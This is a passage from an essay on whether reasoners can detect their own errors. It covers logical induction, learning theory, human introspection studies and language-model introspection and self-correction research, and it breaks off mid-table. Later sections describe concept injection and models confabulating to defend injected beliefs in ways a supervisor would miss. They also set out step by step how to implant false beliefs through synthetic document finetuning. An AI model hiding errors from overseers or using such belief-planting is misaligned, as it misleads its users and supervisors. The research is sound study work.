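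Rice's theorem therefore rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people and programs can still prove facts about particular programs. For example, a program that prints 7 and then ends will obviously stop. A checker can also be cautious, approving only programs without loops or other repetition, which always stop, and declining to judge the rest. It will never approve a program that runs forever, though it will decline to judge many that would stop.

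Many neural networks are in one respect easier to check than the programs Rice considered, because they accept inputs of a fixed size and always finish after a fixed number of steps. A network that classifies 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible inputs. In principle, a program could try them all and settle any question about the outputs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, but there are too many pictures for any real computer to try. Even with a complete list of outputs, somebody would have to know what is in the pictures to tell which labels were right.

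Holloway's point about Gödel is roughly correct for a system that tries to prove its own proofs reliable. But trust doesn't usually rest on such a proof. Roush's eyewitness, who lowers her confidence from 95 to 70 percent after reading about other witnesses, hasn't proved anything about her reasoning. The method in the news report doesn't offer such a proof either. Jonathan Bartlett explains in the same article that it gave a network a quick estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, with lower estimates for unusual inputs. Engineers can test such estimates by counting errors, and neither theorem rules that out.

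Holloway also raises a better objection, which depends on neither theorem. A very slight change to a picture of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers learned from such experiments that a network's estimate of its own reliability can be badly wrong.

### Trust without proof

Standard probability theory isn't much help to a reasoner who is unsure about mathematics, because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what the reasoner knows. For example, an ideal Bayesian who knows the definition of π must already be certain of its 87,653rd digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day, while a slower process proves theorems one by one.

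"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The paper's algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept being wrong in the same recognisable way, some trader could exploit the pattern, so such errors must disappear in the long run.

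A reasoner of this type, called a logical inductor, can learn to trust arithmetic without proving it consistent. Any computable rule can set a maximum proof length for each day, such as 10ⁿ symbols on day n. If arithmetic is consistent, the reasoner's probability that no proof within that day's limit leads to a contradiction approaches 1. Its probability that arithmetic is consistent with no limit on proof length approaches a value below 1, because the axioms are compatible with both answers. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses "finitary" for the weaker form of trust, which covers only proofs up to a set length.

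Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a program would also pass this test if it assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction. Unlike that program, a logical inductor given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories learns to distrust them promptly, even if their shortest contradictions are extremely long.

It also learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, and with an error that shrinks over time,

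P_now(A, given that P_later(A) is above p) ≥ p

Suppose a logical inductor now gives a sentence a probability of 0.2. Conditional on later giving it more than 0.95, the inductor already gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.95. It therefore expects to change its mind only for good reasons. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the inductor has a high expectation of being right, not a proof. According to *Löb's Theorem*, researchers considered the obstacle much less important after this discovery.

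A sentence can refer to the reasoner's own probability for it, as in "tomorrow at ten, the probability of this sentence will be below 80 percent". Becoming confident in this sentence makes it false, and coming to doubt it makes it true. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's probabilities approach 80 percent so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether they will fall above or below it. Knowing the exact future probability would settle whether such a sentence was true, so the trust theorem uses only an approximate value.

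A logical inductor can also recover from errors that would be permanent for a Bayesian. Someone could set all its probabilities to zero on day 23 and it would still count as a logical inductor, because the definition concerns only long-run behaviour. For the same reason, the definition guarantees nothing about any particular day, so its probabilities could be nonsense for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and say that its guarantees may take a very long time to have any effect.

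Logical inductors also rely on whatever process supplies their theorems. If that process used pessimistic arithmetic, a logical inductor would approach certainty that arithmetic is inconsistent. Yet for any computable limit on proof length, it would also become almost sure that no proof within that limit reaches a contradiction. It would trust its future beliefs as much as before, and more thinking wouldn't correct the false axiom.

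### Settling on an answer without knowing it

Learning from examples also has limits. In a model that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, a learner receives an endless stream of examples from an unknown set and after each one guesses which set they come from. The learner identifies the set in the limit if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct answer.

Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the learner always guesses the set that ends at the largest number it has seen. If the true set runs from 1 to 7, the guess becomes correct when 7 appears and never changes again. But the learner can't tell that it has finished, because 8 might still appear. Jain, Kinber and colleagues also note in *Learning Recursive Functions Refutably* that the learner doesn't know when it has reached its final answer.

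Adding "all numbers" to these candidates makes the task impossible. An opponent can show the learner 1 until it guesses {1}, then 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on. If the learner never makes the next guess, it fails to identify that finite set. If it makes every guess, the opponent eventually shows every number, but the learner never settles on "all numbers". Labelled examples, which also show which numbers are not in the set, make the task possible again. The learner can guess "all numbers" until an example shows that some number is excluded.

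### Announcing that no hypothesis fits

In Gold's model, the true set is always one of the candidates. Mukouchi and Arikawa observe in *Inductive Inference Machines That Can Refute Hypothesis Spaces* (1993) that when it isn't, most learners will search forever for a better hypothesis, and usually no one can tell when to stop them.

In the 1970s, Eliana Minicozzi and then Lenore and Manuel Blum studied reliable inference, which requires that a learner never settle on a wrong hypothesis. If it can't identify the target, it must keep changing its hypothesis. A misspecified Bayesian learner, by contrast, may settle on the least bad hypothesis it has. Labelled examples make reliable inference possible for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate and check. The learner keeps the first hypothesis that fits every example so far, and some example eventually rules out each wrong one.

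When the candidates include every finite set of numbers, a learner that sees only positive examples can reliably identify the true set only if no candidate is infinite. Suppose the learner can identify the set of even numbers. At some point, perhaps after seeing 2, 4 and 6, it must settle on that answer so firmly that no further even number would change its guess. If the true set is just {2, 4, 6}, the examples will keep repeating those three numbers, and the learner will never correct its guess.

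A reliable learner never settles permanently on a false answer, but it gives no clear warning when it will never find the right one. After changing its mind a hundred times, it might be about to find the right answer, or there might be no right answer for it to find.

Mukouchi and Arikawa therefore defined refutable inference, in which the learner must identify the true set if it is among the candidates. If it isn't, the learner must announce after a finite number of examples that no candidate fits, and stop. How a wrong candidate differs from the true set determines whether the examples can expose the error.

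| Only candidate | True set | Positive example that refutes it | Labelled example that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | All numbers | 3 | 3 is in the set |
| Even numbers | Multiples of 4 | None | 2 is not in the set |
| All numbers | Even numbers | None | 3 is not in the set |

A learner whose hypotheses include one that permits everything can never learn from positive examples alone that all its hypotheses are wrong. For example, if a learner sees only members of an unknown set of numbers, seeing 3 refutes the hypothesis "only even numbers", but no member can refute "all numbers", whatever the true set is.

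Mukouchi and Arikawa show that refutable inference from positive examples is possible only for quite narrow classes, in which every non-empty subset of a candidate must also be a candidate. The class of sets with at most three numbers qualifies, because a fourth different number rules them all out. The class of sets with exactly two numbers fails because a learner that sees only 5, 5, 5 and so on can never rule out that a second number will appear.

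Labelled examples let a learner refute much richer classes. One such class contains every set made up of all the multiples of at most two primes, such as the numbers divisible by 2 or 7. If the true set contains three different primes, they rule out every candidate, and examples from any other set outside the class also rule them all out. Mukouchi and Arikawa prove similar results for languages defined by a limited number of rules.

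The limit on the number of rules or primes matters because no finite number of labelled examples can refute a class that contains every finite set. Some finite set will always fit the examples. Following the Bayesian advice to consider more hypotheses makes a learner less likely to leave out the truth, but the hypothesis space can become so wide that no evidence could show that the truth is missing.

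Jain and colleagues studied weaker ways for a learner to announce that it can't identify a computable function. One type of learner may withdraw its announcement and try again, as long as it eventually settles on either the right answer or a refusal. Another only has to repeat its announcement infinitely often when it can't learn the function, which is equivalent to reliable inference. Each relaxation lets learners handle more classes of functions but makes the announcements less useful. For example, an observer can't be sure that an announcement is final if the learner may withdraw it.

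Matsumoto and Shinohara (1994) proposed a version closer to statistics in *Refutably Probably Approximately Correct Learning*. Their learner looks for a good approximation instead of an exact answer, and it has to refute an inadequate class with high probability, not with certainty.

Mukouchi and Arikawa's learners, however, treat every example as accurate, so a single false label could make one of them reject a class that contains the truth. The genealogist's records may contain errors. When an entry conflicts with everything she considers possible, she may have missed a possibility or the clerk may have made a mistake, and she can't use a theorem about error-free examples to determine which.

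## What introspection reaches in people and in language models

When the genealogist's records conflict, she might turn from the records and ask herself why she trusts her index, how sure she is of it, and whether she already half suspects it is wrong. Introspection is a system's report about its own internal states that is caused by those states. It can help her find the error only if her mind contains information about the error and her report includes that information.

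Having information, using it and being able to report it are different things. Suppose a woman driving home after heavy rain turns left at a fork, and she remembers that the right-hand road floods. She uses that fact if it makes her turn left, and she can report it if she gives it as her reason when a passenger asks. But she may turn left out of habit, or turn left because of the flooding and say that she likes the view. The passenger can't easily tell these cases apart, and sometimes the driver can't either.

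### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the share of people choosing each one rose from left to right (12, 17, 31 and 40 percent). People explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people seldom observe what causes their choices. In their view, people guess from common ideas about why anyone would prefer one pair of stockings, and a stranger could often guess just as accurately.

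Smith and Miller (1978) objected that this test is unfair because each person saw only their own choice, and the effect of position shows up only in a comparison of many people. The percentages partly support them. Without any effect of position, about 25 percent of people would have chosen the right-hand pair, so position has to explain only 15 of every 40 choices of that pair. The people who made the other 25 choices may have been right to deny that position influenced them, but they were still wrong about the workmanship, since the pairs didn't differ.

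In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately say what they are thinking while they work on a problem, but that their reports become unreliable when they must explain afterwards why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a good deal about their current feelings and plans. The genealogist can therefore probably say accurately that she trusts her index, but her account of why she trusts it deserves less confidence.

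### Choice blindness

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice if someone swapped the outcome of their choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter even counting those who later claimed to have suspected something. Many who missed the swap readily explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

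The explanations might be less absurd than they look. Someone holding a photograph can truthfully say what is attractive about it, and people may not bother to remember a choice as minor as one between two strangers' faces. People can also detect the swap more often with help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Petitmengin et al., 2013), an interviewer guided people through a detailed description of how they had chosen before showing them the swapped photograph, and they detected the swap 80 percent of the time. They must have had access to information that ordinary questioning had not brought out.

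### Deficits that a patient cannot notice

After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some patients can't move their left arm but insist they can. When asked to clap, a patient may swing her right hand to the middle of her body and say she has clapped. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914. On one explanation, the brain normally detects paralysis by comparing the movement it expected with the movement that occurred, and the stroke has damaged this comparison too. If so, more careful introspection wouldn't help the patient, because she has lost the process that would have revealed the paralysis.

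The denial may be partly a defence against terrible news, as others have proposed, but that doesn't explain why the condition is much more common after damage to the right half of the brain than the left, or why cold water in the left ear makes some patients admit the paralysis for a short time. Some patients who deny the paralysis still approach two-handed tasks in a way that allows for it, so they seem to use information that they can't report.

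Fotopoulou and colleagues (2009) describe a woman who stopped denying her paralysis as soon as she watched a video of herself, and the denial didn't return. This is only one case, but the video gave her evidence that didn't depend on the damaged comparison.

### Reading a network's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its units computes a number called an activation. The activations change from one text to the next, while the model's weights stay the same. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the activations.

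Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained a probe to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. On one set of trivia questions, the probe scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked whether its own answers were true, the model scored 0.74. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, had already found that activations in the LLaMA family of models differed between genuine and invented answers. Results of this kind led Agolli to suggest that an agent's confidence might carry information its self-assessment lacks.

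The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on many answers already labelled right or wrong, while the model had no such training in judging its own answers. Probes trained on one kind of question also tended to do worse on others, so they hadn't learned a general marker of truth. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not use.

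### Concept injection

To test whether a model can report its own activations, a researcher needs to know what is in them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by putting something there. The method, concept injection, has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer when someone asks it to talk about a word such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for the concept.
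2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. Add the vector to the activations while the model processes the question and answers it:

   altered activations = normal activations + strength × concept vector

4. Count a success only if the model claims to detect a thought before it has mentioned the word, then names the concept correctly in a coherent answer.

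The order in step 4 matters because the injection also makes the model likely to write about bread. If the model had already written about bread, it could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting a thought. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. With weak injections it usually detected nothing, and with strong ones it produced rambling text about the concept. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting any thought, then added that the ocean remained calm.

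Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He wrote the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into its activations from just before that word, the model said it had intended the word. Its judgement therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text, and altering those activations could make it claim a word it hadn't produced.

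### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public. One of them, Qwen, detected an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent answers at its best layer, but it named the concept in no more than 13.9 percent at any layer. When it guessed wrong, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the concept was. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer and right ones later, after about 43 words at one layer.

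If the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, the model detected it nearly as often but named the concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model detects a disturbance but not its content, then guesses the concept, and that a continuing injection pushes the guess towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. In the terms used for the genealogist, the model detects the disturbance without localising it.

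Qwen's apparent detection of injected thoughts may partly reflect a general tendency to say yes. At one setting, injections also led it to claim 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so this tendency doesn't fully explain its answers at that setting. At many other layers, however, it said yes as often when asked about another model as when asked about itself.

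In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how another model, Gemma 3 27B, arrives at its answer. By default, a group of internal features called gates pushes it to answer "no". Injections activate many other features, each responding to its own kind of disturbance, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. If they began the model's answer for it, it could still name the concept in 46.2 percent of trials, compared with 57.7 percent without the reset, so naming relies largely on other parts of the network.

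The habit of answering "no" comes from training. Before engineers trained it as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model became able to tell the difference when engineers trained it to prefer the better of two answers. Training can also hide this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent.

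A prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found internal signs that a Qwen model detected injected concepts even though it denied any injection. When its prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9 percent of injections instead of 0.3 percent, with hardly any more false alarms. It also got better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected. They take this as evidence that the model can detect something about the concept itself, and not only that an injection occurred. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to give it as an answer, whether or not the model recognises it.

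### What counts as unusual

A model could pass Lindsey's test just by detecting that its activations are unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these as injected thoughts too. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text.

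Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not claim that models lack the ability. They want evidence that a model represents its own states as its own. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would detect many injections, but few people would call it introspection. One could reply that this standard is strict, since a driver can use a warning light without knowing how it works.

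An injected concept stands out from the model's normal activations, but a false belief learned in training has helped shape those activations, much as it could shape the expectations used in Anderson and Perlis's metacognitive loop. A detector that flags departures from normal activations would, if anything, flag the removal of the belief.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Smaller models seem unable even to report that something has changed inside them. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, scoring 0.5007 where 0.5 is guessing. Yet in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the size of the change, a probe of the activations detected whether they had been altered, with 95.8 percent accuracy in one and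 75 percent in the other. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated lower confidence in it after an intervention. Its confidence scored 0.647, so some information about the change reached its output, though not the yes-or-no answer that a supervisor would read.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) followed the language model OLMo through its training. They gave it nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations for one of them, and asked it which sentence they had disturbed.

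| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (pieces of text) | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The activations contained the answer long before the model could report it. A probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights, at 37.2 percent, because a disturbance leaves traces in later activations. The final model's ability to report the answer also depended on which layer Rubin and colleagues disturbed. When they disturbed a later layer with the same relative strength, the model's accuracy was only 37.7 percent.

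### Predicting one's own answers

Some researchers avoid artificial disturbances by asking models about their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues gave a model a hypothetical prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second letter or whether it would be an even number. They then ran the prompt separately to check. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time before training on such questions and 49.4 percent after.

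To rule out that the model had simply learned facts about itself from this training, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B still predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, though GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that current leading models also have privileged access to their own behaviour, without special training.

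A model might predict its own answer by partly working it out and then inspecting the result. If so, it would predict its mistakes as easily as its correct answers. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia could correctly predict that its answer to a question about the capital would begin with S.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can act on a preference long before it can report it. They trained a model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine to pick for Gregor Samsa, by weighing noise, price and other features in proportions they never stated. In separate conversations, they asked it for the proportions. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later these correlations rose to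 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. The preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce reports could use them. Of the Qwen models they tried, only the largest showed this late improvement, and two smaller ones ended up with reports that tended to contradict their choices.

### Training reports to follow their causes

A model can learn to give accurate reports that don't depend on the thing it reports. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to state the activation of a single unit. The reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers secretly set the unit to a different value, many reports did not reflect the change, especially for units in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that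 usually go with it.

Tang and colleagues corrected this by changing the unit's value during training and rewarding the model for reporting the new value. Its reports then followed the changes and were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to new positions in the text but not to units or layers left out of the training, so the model would need more training for each of those.

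Training can also make models good at Lindsey's task. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5 percent of injections and named 71.2 percent of the concepts, including ones left out of the training, with no false alarms. Engineers can train models to report injections because they know what they injected. To train a model to report its false beliefs in the same way, they would already need to know which of its beliefs were false.

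### Defending a planted belief

An injection can also change what a model treats as its task. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked six models that write out their reasoning to compose a haiku on one topic, such as a cellphone. While each model processed the request, he injected the activations it has when it is about to write about another topic, such as a quark. The models reasoned and wrote about the injected topic. When he asked them to quote the request word for word, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic.

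Warnings hardly helped. Even when the prompt repeated the true topic and included a warning that something was off, only about 3 percent of the poems kept to that topic. In the one model whose reasoning he analysed in this way, 29 percent of the warned responses contained a made-up story about the user, such as "they probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake". The other 71 percent just asserted the injected topic.

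The injection was strong and lasted for one request, so it differs a good deal from a belief that a model acquires over months of training. It may also have overwritten the topic wherever the model needed one, in which case "defence" overstates what followed. One control counts against the simplest version of that explanation. When Ou injected only into the later instruction to quote the request and the warning, leaving both untouched, one model still misquoted the topic in seven of eight cases.

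A supervisor who compared the model's report with its poem would have seen that they matched perfectly, and could have found the fault only by looking at the original request.

### True reports of false beliefs

Ou's models were wrong about the request, but in one sense they reported their own state correctly. They reported that their task was to write a haiku about a quark, which was the task they were carrying out, so better introspection wouldn't have exposed the error.

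Likewise, if the genealogist says she is 90 percent sure that Thomas Hale was her ancestor, a perfect record of her mind could confirm that she believes this and is 90 percent sure of it. Only the parish registers can show that he died aged two and so could not have been her ancestor. A system can learn from accurate introspection what it believes, and perhaps how firmly, but not whether the belief is true.

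Some philosophers think that people find out what they believe by considering the subject of the belief, rather than by looking inward. Singh and colleagues attribute this "transparency" view to Alex Byrne. If these philosophers are right, the genealogist would answer "Do I believe that Hale was my ancestor?" by considering whether he was. That would involve the same index and the same reasoning as before, so the genealogist would get the same answer.

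Introspection can still help find a flaw. It may reveal that two beliefs contradict each other, or show what a belief is based on, as when Yudkowsky's acquaintance realised that he expected no nuclear war out of "pure hope". To recognise this as a flaw, however, the man also had to know that hoping doesn't prevent wars, which he couldn't learn by examining his hope. Likewise, a feeling of doubt is of little use without a scored record of past answers, which Roush's recalibration also needs.

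A probe has the same limitation because it learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using examples that a person has marked. If that person had marked the genealogist's answers against her faulty index, the probe would have learned to flag answers that disagreed with the index, including true ones.

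## Whether language models notice their own false beliefs

The genealogist might make a slip, such as typing 1714 when the register has 1741. She will probably notice it if she rereads the entry, because she knows the right date. But rereading won't help her notice her false belief that Thomas Hale was her ancestor, because she knows nothing that contradicts it.

A language model can make a slip, such as writing that seven eights are fifty-four and then multiplying correctly on a second try, or it can hold a false belief, such as having learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When a model fails to correct itself, it may lack the knowledge to see the error, or it may have the knowledge and not use it.

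### The same error in someone else's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replied. In the other, Tsui wrote the error into the model's own reply and let the model carry on from there. A model that corrects the user but not itself has the knowledge it needs, so its failure is a slip. Tsui measures the gap like this:

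blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 60 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 21 of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65 percent (1 − 21/60).

The average blind spot was 64.5 percent across 14 models that answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial sums to real mistakes in difficult mathematics. Problems about logic and keeping track of objects gave a similar average of 62.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a smaller blind spot of 41.4 percent.

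Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. Tsui thinks models rarely correct themselves because their training data contains few examples of self-correction. Engineers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on sample conversations, and in most of the collections Tsui examined, the typical answer contains no "wait", "however" or similar word. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, learn from text full of such words, and they had little or no blind spot. Tsui also trained a small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. The tests involved mathematics but over 98 percent of the examples did not, so the model had probably learned a habit of checking.

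However, every answer in these tests contained an error, so adding "Wait" was always appropriate. Tsui had also planted the errors, and the models might never have made them on their own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, so at least that share were slips. The rest may have been false beliefs, or slips that the models missed even when presented as someone else's.

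### Judging an answer after giving it

A language model that always picks the most probable next piece of text can't use those probabilities to detect a wrong choice, because whatever it picks has the highest probability. To catch an error, it needs a second assessment that can differ from the first. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to human memory, where someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that her guess is wrong.

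Researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and had it answer again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. It judged 98 percent of its right answers correct, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97 percent of the time, though only about a third of its new answers were right. Altogether, it corrected about one in six of its wrong answers.

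Gemma did have a second assessment. Its stated confidence helped predict which of its wrong answers it would reject, scoring 0.737 where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities it had given to the words of the answer didn't help, scoring 0.481. A probe of the activations just after the answer also gave some indication of which changed answers would be right, scoring 0.614, while the model's outward signals together scored 0.475. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has information about whether it knows a better answer but doesn't report it. The evidence from Gemma's trivia answers is modest, but the same kind of probe scored 0.774 on a smaller Qwen model and 0.862 on a task about how one sentence relates to another.

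Recognition can correct recall only if the model has learned the truth. A model that had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would recall Sydney and then judge it correct. Some of the wrong answers Gemma approved probably came from false beliefs like this, but the experiment can't show how many.

### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, argues that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves. Li gave three models 500 school mathematics problems, then asked each about the solutions it had got wrong. In Li's view, stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the question, which are harder to correct than bad arithmetic.

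| Model | Right at first | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 5 (17%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 43 (29%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 45 (27%) |

DeepSeek corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it made only 30, and three more corrections would have brought its share level with GPT-3.5's. The evidence about depth is even weaker, because each model classified its own errors. Even by those classifications, bad arithmetic caused 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors and only 37 percent of Claude's, yet Claude corrected slightly more. All three models are also several generations old.

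Claude corrected far more errors than it detected. A model can correct an error without detecting it by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. The detection rates are hard to interpret because Li measured them only on wrong solutions, so a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100 percent.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to revise their answers to several kinds of problem without outside help. In one kind, the model has to mark each statement in a list as true or false so that a set of logical conditions all hold. A combination that works is hard to find but easy to check. Each model corrected the following share of its wrong answers.

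| Model | Logical conditions | Reasoning, open answers | Reasoning, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 22% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 9% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on all three kinds of problem. It corrected the largest share of its errors on the logical conditions and the smallest on the open questions, so stronger models' errors were not consistently harder to correct. Whether the model could check its answer seems to matter more. Stav and colleagues found the same tendency within the reasoning problems, where revision helped most on those that two other language models had rated as easy to verify.

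Revision can also turn right answers into wrong ones. On the logical conditions, no model changed more than 2.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 percent from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

### What outside feedback adds

If someone with the answer key had told Claude Haiku to revise only its wrong answers, its accuracy would have risen from 35 to 47.75 percent instead of falling to 34.5, because it would have kept its corrections without losing any right answers. The model would have been no better at finding errors, because the person with the key would have found them. Stav and colleagues note that some earlier reports of successful self-correction depended on this kind of help. When nobody has a key, a search engine or a program that runs the model's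 code can sometimes identify the errors instead.

Telling a model only that it has made an error helps less, and the timing matters. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which often work out several solutions before they answer. Without feedback, the later solutions did more harm than good. Excluding problems where the first and later solutions were all correct, the later ones corrected a wrong first solution in at most 7.1 percent of cases and undid a correct one in 13 to 21 percent.

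This result is compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, because the two studies tested different kinds of errors. Tsui planted errors, many of which the models could recognise, whereas Jiang and colleagues studied errors the models had made themselves and had already had a chance to notice.

Jiang and colleagues then told a model that it had made an error near the start. When they told it during its first solution, it corrected the error 67.1 percent of the time. In nearly all the other cases it made what they call a fake correction, changing the wording but still reasoning from the same mistake. During later solutions, 64.2 percent of its responses were fake corrections, 31.1 percent were refusals, and less than 5 percent were real corrections.

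The researchers also used other language models to mark the errors in each solution and judge which errors had caused others. When the researchers corrected only an error that followed from an earlier one, the earlier error kept producing more. When they corrected the original error, new ones appeared more slowly, even if it had already caused several. Similarly, if the genealogist deleted false cousins one at a time but left Thomas Hale in the tree, she would keep adding new ones.

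### Implanting a false belief

When a model makes an error naturally, researchers seldom know whether it had the knowledge to notice the error. To study false beliefs, they can implant one, so that they know exactly what is wrong and what the model knew before. Concept injection changes a model's activations for a single conversation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead changed the weights through synthetic document finetuning, which continues training a finished model on invented documents that take a false claim for granted.

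1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and consequences.
2. Have a language model invent many types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then write and revise 40,000 of them. At about 500 tokens each, they come to 20 million tokens.
3. Put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
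4. Train the model on the mixture.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The claims had four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing about the event |
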